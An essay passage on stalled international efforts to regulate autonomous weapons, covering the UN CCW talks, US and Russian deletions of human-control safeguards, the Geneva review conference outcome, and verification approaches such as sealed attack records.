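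In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, since neither leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision. The statement created no inspections and set no minimum time for deciding, so a leader could comply by approving within a minute whatever a computer recommended.

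Little has built on it since. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement involving the United States. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that Washington and Beijing are both abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI in war.

### The United Nations talks

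Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Most governments want rules on autonomous weapons. The treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 156 states had backed a UN General Assembly resolution that anticipated negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

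The United States and Russia resisted these proposals. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the peace organisation WILPF. On the last day of talks in September, the two countries had safeguards removed from the draft, including a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) attributes this finding to the Washington Post. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, also lists requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably among the deletions. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

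The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute but still wanted to negotiate from the remaining text, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Britain and China supported further work under the convention, by consensus or with broad support.

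The report usefully defines a weapon's category by what the weapon can do, not by what its designers intended, as the group's chairman explained in another United Nations transcript. A state therefore couldn't exempt a fully autonomous weapon by promising to use it only with an operator.

A bloc of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push at the November review conference in Geneva to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A clear majority initially backed a slower plan. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank.

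| When | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia objected to the word "negotiate". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The ICRC has the better case, because the final text leaves open whether the instrument will bind anyone, and Russia or the United States can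 still block it.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Members can also leave such a treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

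On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister's office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan is for AI in general, was prompted partly by fear of AI that improves itself, and has no agreed text yet. Disclosing incidents could help with weapons too, if governments were willing to include them. But the G20 also works by consensus, so any member, including Russia or the United States, could block an agreement.

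### Rules that work even if the other side cheats

Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have trouble confirming that a drone will always wait for a human decision, because its owner could show them one version of the software and install another after they leave. Many governments would refuse to show inspectors any software at all. In September, Turkey opposed a binding treaty and put on record that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

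Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. A force would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and give an international body a short code calculated from that record. If someone later questioned the attack, investigators could open the record and recalculate the code, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the record. The method keeps the contents secret until an investigation, but it can't prove that the record was originally accurate, and it comes too late to stop an attack.

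Because verification is so weak, a good test for any proposal is whether a government would still want it if it knew its rival was cheating. A hotline almost always passes this test. Limits on time and area often pass, because they protect a force's troops and aircraft from its own mistakes. A rule against automatic retaliation passes if the force has good defences or enough weapons out of the enemy's reach.

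Keeping forces apart requires cooperation, but each side can see whether the other is complying and, if not, return to its old positions. Having machines turn back whenever they lose contact makes sense on patrol but fails in a war with heavy jamming. A ban on machines that target people is harder to sustain, because a side that complies may lose a significant advantage and can't easily tell whether its enemy is complying too. States might still accept that disadvantage to protect wounded and surrendering soldiers, including their own, but they would do so for humanitarian rather than military reasons.
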